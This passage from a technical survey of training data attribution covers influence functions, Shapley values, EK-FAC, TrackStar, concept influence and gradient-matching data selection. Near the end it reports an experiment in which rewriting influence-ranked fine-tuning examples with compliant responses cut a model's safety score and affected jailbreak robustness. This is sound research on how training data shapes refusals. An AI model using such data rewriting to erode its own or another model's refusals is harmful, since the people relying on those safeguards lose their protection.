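The size of MAGIC's lead depends partly on how Ilyas and Engstrom defined the task. They fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so two runs differ only in the missing data. Without seed noise, a near-perfect score is possible. They also removed as little as 1% of the data, which suits an estimate based on a derivative. At that level, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. Its predictions became less accurate as they removed more, up to 20%.

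Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Vary and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, but removed half the data and averaged over five seeds. In that setup, EK-FAC averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464, compared with the 0.257 in the table.

Quirke and colleagues did not test training loss or gradient size alone, and Park, Bae, Ilyas and their co-authors do not list either as a baseline. The case against loss as a predictor of these retraining results is therefore the general argument about queries, not a measured score. The closest published baseline is the dot product of two gradients at a single checkpoint, which, unlike loss or gradient size, depends on the query. In tests of short training runs, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that this baseline's LDS was near zero.

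### Data Shapley

Data Shapley, from Ghorbani and Zou (2019), also involves retraining on many subsets, but it answers a different question. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. If $V(S)$ is a model's performance after training on the subset $S$, the value of example $i$ among $n$ examples is

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{D}\setminus i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[V(S\cup i) - V(S)\right]$$

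An example's Shapley value is the average improvement in performance from adding it to the training data, taken over every order in which the examples could be added. The values of all the examples add up to the difference in performance between training on all the data and training on none.

In the earlier example, a network needs at least one of two identical photographs. Whichever is added first gets the credit, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. This is a fair way to pay the two photographers. But removing one photograph would do no damage, while its Shapley value suggests it would do half the damage of removing both.

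Quirke and colleagues write that Shapley values would in principle solve data attribution exactly, which is true of dividing credit but not of predicting the effect of deleting a particular example. Computing the values exactly also takes $2^n$ training runs, which is 1,024 for the ten bus sentences.

### Many minima and random seeds

A large neural network has many minima, which already breaks the assumptions behind influence functions. These minima are often connected by directions in which the loss is flat, so the Hessian has zero curvature in those directions and cannot be inverted. Adding a small constant to the curvature makes the calculation possible, but the size of the constant affects the answer. Bae and colleagues' analysis suggests setting it to one divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps.

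Bayesian influence functions need no Hessian. They consider a whole range of possible parameters, in which those with a lower total training loss are more probable. If the probability is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta))$, then the average of any behaviour $f$ responds to the weight of example $i$ as

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{d w_i} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left(f,\ \ell(z_i;\theta)\right)$$

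If the query's loss and the training example's loss tend to rise and fall together across these parameters, removing the example should raise the query's loss. The prediction depends on how the training example's loss varies, not on how high it is. For the Bayesian model of the bus sentences, which gives "late" a probability of 9/12, the formula predicts that removing a "late" sentence lowers this probability by 0.021, and the actual drop is 0.023.

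*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applies the idea to a single trained network by sampling parameters near the trained ones. The method matched the best classical influence functions, and its compute grew more slowly with model size. It is most useful for a few specific queries, where preparing an approximate Hessian would take most of the compute.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues define contribution as a change to the distribution of possible models. To predict the new distribution, they train models with several seeds and use unrolled differentiation to estimate where each would have ended up without the removed data. They then compare the models' outputs before and after this change. On a small data set about the strength of concrete, the predicted outputs were closer to those of retrained models than the original outputs were. They also found handwritten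 digits whose removal would mainly change the spread between models rather than the average, and retraining confirmed this. Finally, they prove that, under certain assumptions, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function as training gets longer, even without a unique minimum, which gives a reason why classical influence functions work at all in neural networks.

Because the true effect of an example varies between training runs, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) recommends reporting the variance of an influence estimate and trusting the estimate only when that variance is small enough.

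### Errors that build up along a training run

Methods that follow training step by step can still give inaccurate estimates. Most of them assume ordinary gradient descent, but most developers now train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared it and the gradient-descent version with the exact effect of leaving an example out of one training step. The table shows rank correlations with that effect.

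| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming gradient descent | Assuming AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

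The right optimiser always helped, but the learning rate, which sets the step size, mattered at least as much for the small network. Most of the remaining error comes from approximating a curved response with a straight line. Larger steps make this approximation worse, and the errors accumulate over later steps.

Based on this, Deng and colleagues suggest selecting data by scoring the candidates at each step by their estimated effect on validation loss $K$ steps later, and training on the best ones. A small or moderate $K$ worked at least as well as tracing examples through a complete earlier run. The best $K$ grew from 5 to 25 as the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, so they recommend tuning the two together. They compared influence-based rules only with each other, so their results don't show how much better any of them is than selecting by loss.

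Lee and colleagues found an even sharper limit on how far back one can trace an effect. They trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC. In a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivative made the scores finite, but their LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, which is no better than chance with only 12 subsets. Over four windows of 100 steps in a larger model, however, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99.

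Ilyas and Engstrom warned that MAGIC works only if a small change in the data weights causes a small change in the derivative. They found that training for a few hundred steps first is often enough to ensure this, but MAGIC then gives no scores for the data used in those steps.

Even the accurate rankings applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the correlations between rankings of the same blocks of text were between −0.01 and 0.09. But the same types of text, worked examples of arithmetic and simple sums, were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in run after run. In a separate test, the model solved none of 200 held-out problems when trained without the worked examples, compared with 148 when the same amount of random data was removed instead. A type of text can thus be essential even if no particular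 example of it has a consistent effect.

### Retraining from scratch or training further

These results make it harder to choose what an influence estimate should predict. Most of the tests above average over models retrained from scratch with different seeds. That average is the natural target for unlearning, and it also suits someone choosing data for the next model, because that model will have a different seed.

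Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people often want to know about one particular model, and averaging over seeds doesn't show how that model would have turned out if its data alone had been different. They add that anyone who could predict individual models perfectly could also get the average by repeating the calculation for many seeds. That is right in principle, but the near-zero correlations between runs suggest that it could take many repetitions, each needing a full training run and a backward pass.

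People who have only the finished model can instead train it further with and without the example, as in Wei and colleagues' test. Quirke and colleagues note that the developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final checkpoint. For these models, MAGIC and SOURCE can cover only the fine-tuning that users do themselves.

Bae and colleagues object that continued training may mostly measure the effect of the extra steps, especially if the original training was unfinished. Wei and colleagues try to deal with this by adjusting for the extra training and averaging over several runs.

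The choice of target also affects which estimate looks best. Wei and colleagues found that methods based only on gradients sometimes predicted further training very well, but became less accurate as that training continued. They were surprised that influence functions, though steadier, were less accurate. This may be because, in the formula for repeated steps, an example's effect after a few steps is close to its gradient multiplied by $\eta K$, with no Hessian involved. The inverse Hessian gives the right answer only after enough steps for the model to settle again.

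## Tracing a language model's grammar and facts to its training text

Retraining on random subsets shows whether influence scores predict a model's outputs, but not whether the highest-scoring text is related to the behaviour being traced. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this for language models by creating cases where they would know the source of a behaviour in advance. They split a corpus into sentences with some property, such as a grammatical construction, and sentences without it. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. If only the first model learned the property, it presumably did so from the sentences withheld from the second, and a good influence estimate should rank those near the top.

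### The split-corpus test

The models use the GPT-2 architecture, have up to 356 million parameters, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. To test grammar, Sindlinger and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow a rule. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The table shows the results at 5.6 billion tokens. Its last column counts the pairs used as queries, which are those that only the model trained on all the text got right.

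| Property | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, property removed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" with a quantifier | There are few cars | There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 |
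| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 |

Negative polarity items are words like "anymore" and "ever" that normally appear only with a negation or in a question. Wh-islands here are questions where "which" must stay next to its noun.

For 103 of the reflexive pairs, the flip went the other way, and only the model trained without reflexive sentences was right. The two models started from the same parameters but saw their data in different orders, so some of the 354 flips in the expected direction are probably due to chance too.

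This problem is worse for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of relations such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", and counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer under three wordings. They trained one pair of models on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text from Common Corpus and another pair on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact the full model knew, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 sentences or more.

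Removing all this text had little effect. On facts with enough support in the corpus, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. The full models correctly answered 52 and 261 facts that the filtered models missed, but the filtered models correctly answered 30 and 158 that the full models missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the filtered models' gains to competition between answers. For instance, a model trained without text about Warsaw is less likely to give Warsaw instead of Prague as the Czech capital. If changes for unrelated reasons were equally common in both directions, they would account for more than half of the 52 and the 261. The low precision on facts could therefore be partly due to the test.

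### Approximating the Hessian of a language model

The Hessian of a model with 356 million parameters has more than $10^{17}$ entries, so every practical influence function replaces it with something smaller. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three replacements. In each case they compressed the gradients with random matrices, as TRAK does, and scaled them to the same length, which makes the score a cosine:

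$$\text{score}(z,q) = \cos\left(\hat H^{-1/2} g_q,\ \hat H^{-1/2} g_z\right)$$

Here $g_q$ and $g_z$ are the compressed gradients of the query and the training sentence, and $\hat H$ is the replacement for the Hessian. The scaling stops sentences with very large gradients from dominating every ranking. It also removes much of the effect of training loss on the score, because a high loss mainly appears as a large gradient.

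GradSim does not use the Hessian, so its score is the similarity of two gradients. It amounts to TracIn with a single checkpoint and takes the least compute.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* and applied it to models with up to 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 160 billion tokens. TrackStar replaces the Hessian with the correlations between gradient components, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$, which can be estimated in one pass over the data. This shrinks directions in which most gradients are large. The full version also mixes in the same matrix computed for the queries.

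Suppose gradients have two uncorrelated components, and the first is typically ten times as large as the second because it reflects something most sentences share. The query's gradient is (10, 1), sentence A's is (10, −1) and sentence B's is (0, 1). GradSim scores A at 0.98 and B at 0.10. TrackStar divides the first component by ten before scoring, which changes the scores to 0 for A and 0.71 for B. B now ranks higher because it matches the query in the second component, which distinguishes one sentence from another.

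K-FAC stays closest to the Hessian. It treats each layer of the network separately and uses the fact that a token's gradient in a layer is the product of two vectors, the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $s$ at the layer's output. If the two are statistically independent, the curvature matrix $F$ of the layer splits into a small matrix for each:

$$F \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$$

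The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has about 18 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about 18 million.

The independence assumption is not quite true, so EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the amount of curvature in each direction. This correction made little difference in a smaller test by Sindlinger and colleagues. K-FAC and EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97, and their average precision differed by 0.2 percentage points, so the researchers used K-FAC for the main results.

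Compute is becoming less of an obstacle to these methods. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that runs several of them on models with 110 billion parameters using four GPUs.

### The ten highest-ranked sentences

For each query, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of about 5 million sentences. They ranked the sentences by how much more they supported the correct sentence than the incorrect one, then counted how many of the top ten had the target property. The figures are percentages for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

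| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Wh-islands | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, but the best precision was only 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues call GradSim consistently the weakest, although TrackStar did much worse than GradSim on wh-islands.

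For comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked the sentences with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. BM25 found reflexives with 100% precision without using a model. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so the contrast between their BM25 scores picks out sentences containing "himself". The researchers had also identified reflexive sentences by looking for such words, so BM25 was applying nearly the same rule, which makes its precision less impressive.

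The same reasoning explains some of BM25's failures. BM25 did worse than the best influence estimate on both polarity items and facts. The polarity pair in the first table differs in the word "not", so BM25 looks for negation with or without "anymore". For "Paris is in France" against "Paris is in Germany", it looks for France and ignores Paris. It tied with the best on wh-islands, which is odd because BM25 ignores word order, the only difference between the two sentences in each pair.

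Labelling errors limit what we can conclude from these percentages. In a hand check of 100 sentences per construction, the wh-island filter had 62% precision and 62% recall, so it included many sentences without the construction and missed many with it. The existential "there" filter had 93% precision and 78% recall. This difference in accuracy may explain some of the gap between the two constructions in the table.

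### Retrieved sentences without the target property

Most of the other highly ranked sentences had something in common with the query. For "the boy hurt himself", K-FAC might retrieve a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee", which also has a pronoun that agrees with its subject. For polarity items, it retrieved sentences with only the negation or only the polarity item. When it did find the full construction, the sentence usually contained the same reflexive or polarity item as the query. This was true of 96% of the retrieved reflexive sentences and 79% of the retrieved polarity sentences.

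For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Counting sentences that mention only one entity as misses is harsh. Earlier work suggested that models learn facts partly from such sentences, and Sindlinger and colleagues had removed many of them for that reason. A model trained on many sentences about France may come to favour "France" as an answer, whatever the question.

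Other retrievals look like side effects of the method. About 22% of top-ten retrievals had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). Scaling gradients to the same length gives a single name in a very short sentence as much weight as a whole long sentence.

Retraining a model without the related sentences can test whether they contributed. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test for 15 grammatical phenomena, using 67-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they ranked about 2.4 million training sentences with EK-FAC and discarded those that matched a filter for the construction itself. They then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting parameters with the same data order.

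For all 15 phenomena in all five models tested, accuracy on new sentence pairs fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the most words in common with the queries, as measured by BM25, lowered accuracy less. Removing 60,000 randomly chosen direct examples also lowered accuracy less for the five phenomena that had enough of them.

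Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11 points, but on the others by only 0.3 points. This is strong evidence that influence functions can find useful text that a search for the construction would miss.

Some of the text is "indirect" only in a narrow sense, however. For a test of reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause, one highly ranked sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which lacks the relative clause but is still a clear example of a reflexive. Accuracy also fell most on phenomena the models had barely learned, including one with an accuracy of 31% before any text was removed. For these phenomena, the removed text may have supported quirks of the test sentences rather than a grammatical rule.

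### Query loss, contrasts and concepts

Most methods use the loss on the query to measure the behaviour they are trying to explain, but this loss can also reflect other behaviours. The loss on "The boy hurt himself" depends on how well the model predicts "boy" and "hurt" as well as "himself", so texts about boys or injuries can rank highly even if they have nothing to do with reflexives.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team found that influence scores seemed to follow surface features of the text more than its meaning. Dai and colleagues add that, in the same work, influential text shared fewer words with the query when the model was larger.

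A contrast between two sentences removes most of the irrelevant part. The losses on "The boy hurt himself" ($s^+$) and "The boy hurt herself" ($s^-$) contain identical terms for the first three words, which cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\mathcal{L}(s^+) - \mathcal{L}(s^-) = \log P(\text{herself} \mid \text{The boy hurt}) - \log P(\text{himself} \mid \text{The boy hurt})$$

The influence on this difference equals the difference between the two influences, because the influence formula is linear in the query's gradient. (Sindlinger and colleagues scale each gradient before subtracting, so in their scores the cancellation is only approximate.)

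For reflexives and polarity items, ranking by the correct sentence alone found far fewer of the target sentences than ranking by the contrast between the correct and incorrect versions. The contrast made little difference for existential "there", wh-islands and facts. However, someone investigating an unexplained output rarely has a matching sentence that differs in exactly the right way, and may not know which version is correct.

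Dai and colleagues also used contrasts, but turned them into a loss. If $m$ is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, their loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. This loss weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 when the two sentences are equally likely and 0.05 at $m = 3$. They therefore found the text that most affects the pairs where the model favours the grammatical sentence least.

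Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, do without a second sentence. They choose a direction $v$ in a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes for an input) that corresponds to a concept such as an "evil" persona. They then measure the behaviour by how strongly the query activates it, $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$. The rest of the influence formula stays the same:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

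In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity verification and freedom-of-speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training texts by topic. The texts identified using query loss covered topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food. Those identified using the concept measure covered conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression, and nearly all of the influence under that measure came from the harmful half of the training data.

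Kowal and colleagues tested the concept measure by removing the examples it ranked highest from the fine-tuning data and retraining the models. On four data sets, each half harmful and half benign, this reduced the models' harmful traits more than removing the examples ranked highest by query loss. The advantage was smaller on a real collection of assistant conversations. There, the concept measure did slightly worse than query loss when they kept very little of the data, but better when they kept more than 10%.

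A much simpler score did best on those conversations. It is the dot product of $v$ with the activations on each training text, and it doesn't use gradients. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the concept measure. But the simpler score sometimes failed completely when the training text was unlike the behaviour, for example when mistakes in maths problems made a model behave badly in general. Any method of this kind also requires knowing beforehand which concept matters.

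### Training tokens with low loss

Even with a well-chosen query, an influence estimate can overlook text that the model has learned thoroughly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trace this to the gradient of the training loss. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to a training token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

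The right-hand gradient is that of the negative log-odds. It points in the same direction as the left-hand gradient but doesn't shrink to zero as $p$ approaches 1. The factor $1-p$ reduces a token's gradient to a hundredth of the log-odds gradient at $p = 0.99$, but only to half of it at $p = 0.5$. The token that states a fact may therefore have almost no weight in a document's score because the model has learned the fact well. Scaling the document's whole gradient afterwards doesn't help, since the unimportant tokens keep their larger share.

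Yu and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. Because the facts were invented, the model could only have learned each one from the documents stating it. They measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ source documents that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked documents. As they raised $N$ from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the queries reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero.

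They tried two changes, computing gradients from the log-odds and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. For a plain dot product of gradients, with 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included, the results were:

| Training gradient | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. BM25 did well without them, because the invented names linked each query to its sources.

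A better test of the changes is to remove the highest-ranked documents and retrain, which Yu and colleagues did for a separate set of real facts. At the largest number of removals, switching to log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, the drop grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the dot product. Most of the gain came from the log-odds, since choosing the top tokens changed the drop by at most six points and sometimes made it smaller.

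A score without the factor $1-p$ is not the derivative that defines an influence function. It may still predict the effect of removal better, for the same reason that the leverage correction did in the straight-line fit. A token's loss, like the residual of the point (15, 9), may be low only because the model trained on it. But log-odds also restore the weight of tokens that any model would predict, like "been" after "has", so log-odds alone cannot identify which tokens the model needed to train on.

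### How far attribution methods agree

Small differences in how a method is implemented can considerably change how it ranks training sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues found close agreement between some versions of K-FAC and EK-FAC, but they also tried a version that simplifies the query gradients so that many queries can share a pass over the data. On a small set of queries, this version's rank correlation with the others was between 0.20 and 0.75. Its precision was always within 6 points of the best, so quite different rankings can place a similar number of relevant sentences at the top.

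Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models, and shared words. Rank correlations between families were low, and those between gradient and embedding methods were negligible. A developer who uses word matching as a quick substitute for influence functions would therefore usually get a different ranking of training examples.

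They also tested how well one method's scores predict which of two random documents another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when word matching was paired with embeddings.

Simple gradient similarity and a Hessian-based method had almost no rank correlation, yet the scores of one predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the two methods agree on the relative importance of documents but not on the full ranking. This seems contradictory, because two rankings that put most random pairs in the same order must have a high rank correlation.

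A likelier explanation is that the prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. If one method ranks four documents 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1, a negative weight predicts every pair correctly. If the methods agreed on some queries and gave reversed rankings on others, accuracy would be high and the average correlation would be near zero. One method could not then safely replace the other, because on the reversed queries it would present the text that most opposed an output as the text that most supported it.

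## Fine-tuning: deleting, upweighting or rewriting influential examples

An influence estimate can find text related to a behaviour without helping anyone change it. The practical test is to alter the highest-ranked examples, retrain, and check whether this works better than altering random examples in the same way. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three alterations: deleting examples, giving them more weight, and rewriting their responses.

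### Three ways to alter the same examples

Researchers studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 instructions and responses from Tülu 3, a public collection. They sought to explain the average log-probability of short abstaining answers to 300 separate questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

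For each model, they ranked the training examples with EK-FAC influence functions and took 1,600 from each end, or 2.5% of the data. The top examples should encourage the model to abstain from answering, and the bottom ones should discourage it. One top example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal. One bottom example is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", followed by a comparison of them anyway.

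Upweighting doubled the chosen examples' weight in the loss. Rewriting kept each instruction but replaced the response with either one of 80 general abstaining answers or one of 20 statements of willingness to comply. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order. The controls made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

Deleting or upweighting influential examples had unstable effects, did not reliably work better than doing the same to randomly selected examples, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Changing the weight or the number of examples had no consistent effect. Rewriting the examples' responses worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained when the responses were rewritten as abstentions.

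| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top of ranking rewritten | Bottom of ranking rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3, 4 billion | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The advantage over random rewriting ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points. The models also declined to answer more questions that they should have answered. For the larger OLMo2 model, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% when the bottom examples were rewritten. The gains were largest on the two kinds of question used to compute influence, and there was no consistent advantage over random rewriting on questions that merely lacked context.

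The compliant responses reduced abstention, again by more than random rewriting did. However, a typical response only states that the model is ready to comply, without answering, so less abstention does not mean that the model learned to answer better.

Rewriting the top examples often caused a large early rise in abstention that faded later in training, while the effect of rewriting the bottom examples tended to build more slowly and keep growing. This may be because many top examples already had abstaining responses, so the model trained on the original data partly caught up. Gemma3 was an exception, as rewriting its top examples had the largest final effect. This may be partly because its bottom examples overlapped unusually often with the other models' top examples.

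### Why rewriting had a larger effect

The bus sentences show that rewriting an example can have a larger effect than deleting it. With eight "late" sentences and two "early" ones, deleting a "late" sentence lowers the probability of "late" from 0.80 to 0.78, and doubling its weight raises it to 0.82. Changing its ending to "early" lowers the probability to 0.70. Deletion has little effect because the seven remaining "late" sentences still support the same ending, but rewriting also adds evidence for the other one.

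Something similar probably happened in fine-tuning. If many other examples also teach the model when to abstain, removing 1,600 makes little difference. Errors in the influence estimates could also explain the weak results, since one pass through the data may not bring the model to the loss minimum that the formula assumes. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

An influence score estimates the effect of an example's original response, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a new one. Luo and colleagues replaced the original responses with abstentions and recalculated the scores, keeping the model and Hessian fixed. The scores rose in every group, and the examples that had originally scored lowest went from discouraging abstention to encouraging it.

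The original ranking seems to have mainly provided a set of instructions close to the target behaviour. Both ends of the ranking were useful, and ranking by the absolute size of the influence worked about as well as using its sign. Luo and colleagues also chose the examples whose activations most strongly indicated an unanswerable question. Rewriting the answers to abstain had much less effect, probably because most of them already did.

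For the smallest model, rewriting examples chosen by influence had larger lasting effects than rewriting those chosen by several other methods, including training loss, gradient size and TRAK. The advantage over loss is unsurprising, because loss doesn't depend on the query. BM25 or another text search would be a harder comparison, since it might find many of the same instructions with far less compute.

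A second experiment tested whether rewriting training examples could change how often the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. On the WildGuard safety test, where higher is safer, the model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.51 when the top-ranked examples were rewritten with compliant responses, and to 0.68 when random examples were. On two tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, random rewriting reduced safety about as much as influence-guided rewriting. Rewriting examples with refusals made the model safer on most tests, but its score on a test of unnecessary refusals fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

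### Choosing training data by gradient matching

Influence estimates can also determine which examples to train on in the first place. The best-known method for fine-tuning comes from Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*. It needs a large pool of instructions and a few examples of the target task, and works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, saving a checkpoint after each. This uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed.
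2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that the Adam optimiser would make for every example in the pool, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute the average gradient of the target examples, separately for each part of the task, and compress it in the same way.
4. Score each pool example by how closely its update matches that gradient.
5. Train a new model on the 5% of examples with the highest scores.

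For a pool example $z$ and a target example $q$, the score is

$$\text{score}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(q;\theta_i),\ \Gamma(z;\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the average learning rate before checkpoint $i$ and $\Gamma$ is the Adam update. This is a version of TracIn, with cosines in place of dot products. When the task has several parts, each pool example keeps its highest score on any of them.

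Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the 5% of examples that LESS selected from a pool of about 270,000 beat fine-tuning on a random 5% by 3.7 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and by 2.6 points on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. On TyDiQA, which has questions in nine languages, LESS scored 56.2, compared with 52.7 for random selection and 54.0 for training on the whole pool. For a Bengali question, BM25 retrieved Bengali text from unrelated tasks, while LESS found an English example of answering a question from a passage.

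### Loss, influence and random choice

Random selection can be hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested perplexity and four other measures of difficulty on three question-answering tasks, and found that choosing the most difficult examples often did no better than choosing at random. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that high prompt loss failed to identify valuable examples in another instruction dataset.

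Pandia and colleagues attribute the problem to poor coverage, because difficult examples may come from only a few parts of the data. To test this, they grouped examples by the model's internal representations, making as many groups as they wanted examples, and picked one at random from each group. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on subsets of a 50,000-example sample of Tülu 3. HumanEval is a programming test.

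| Test | Share selected | Highest perplexity | Random | One per group | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1% | 61.6 | 60.9 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | 25% | 61.7 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| BBH | 1% | 11.5 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| BBH | 25% | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| HumanEval | 1% | 6.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval | 25% | 31.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 | 45.9 |

Selecting high-perplexity examples gave very poor results on two of the tests when only a tiny share of the examples was selected. Taking the highest-perplexity example from each group was also no better than taking a random one.

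In the question-answering tasks, the correlation between poor coverage and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. This probably overstates the importance of coverage, because the calculation combined subsets of different sizes, and larger subsets tend to have both better coverage and higher accuracy. The results for one example per group are stronger evidence.

Gradient matching uses the target task, so it should have an advantage over selecting by difficulty. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, divided a pool into ten bands by distance from the target examples and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. When distance was measured with LESS gradients, closer bands reliably led to lower loss on the target examples. Two distance measures based on text representations showed no such pattern.

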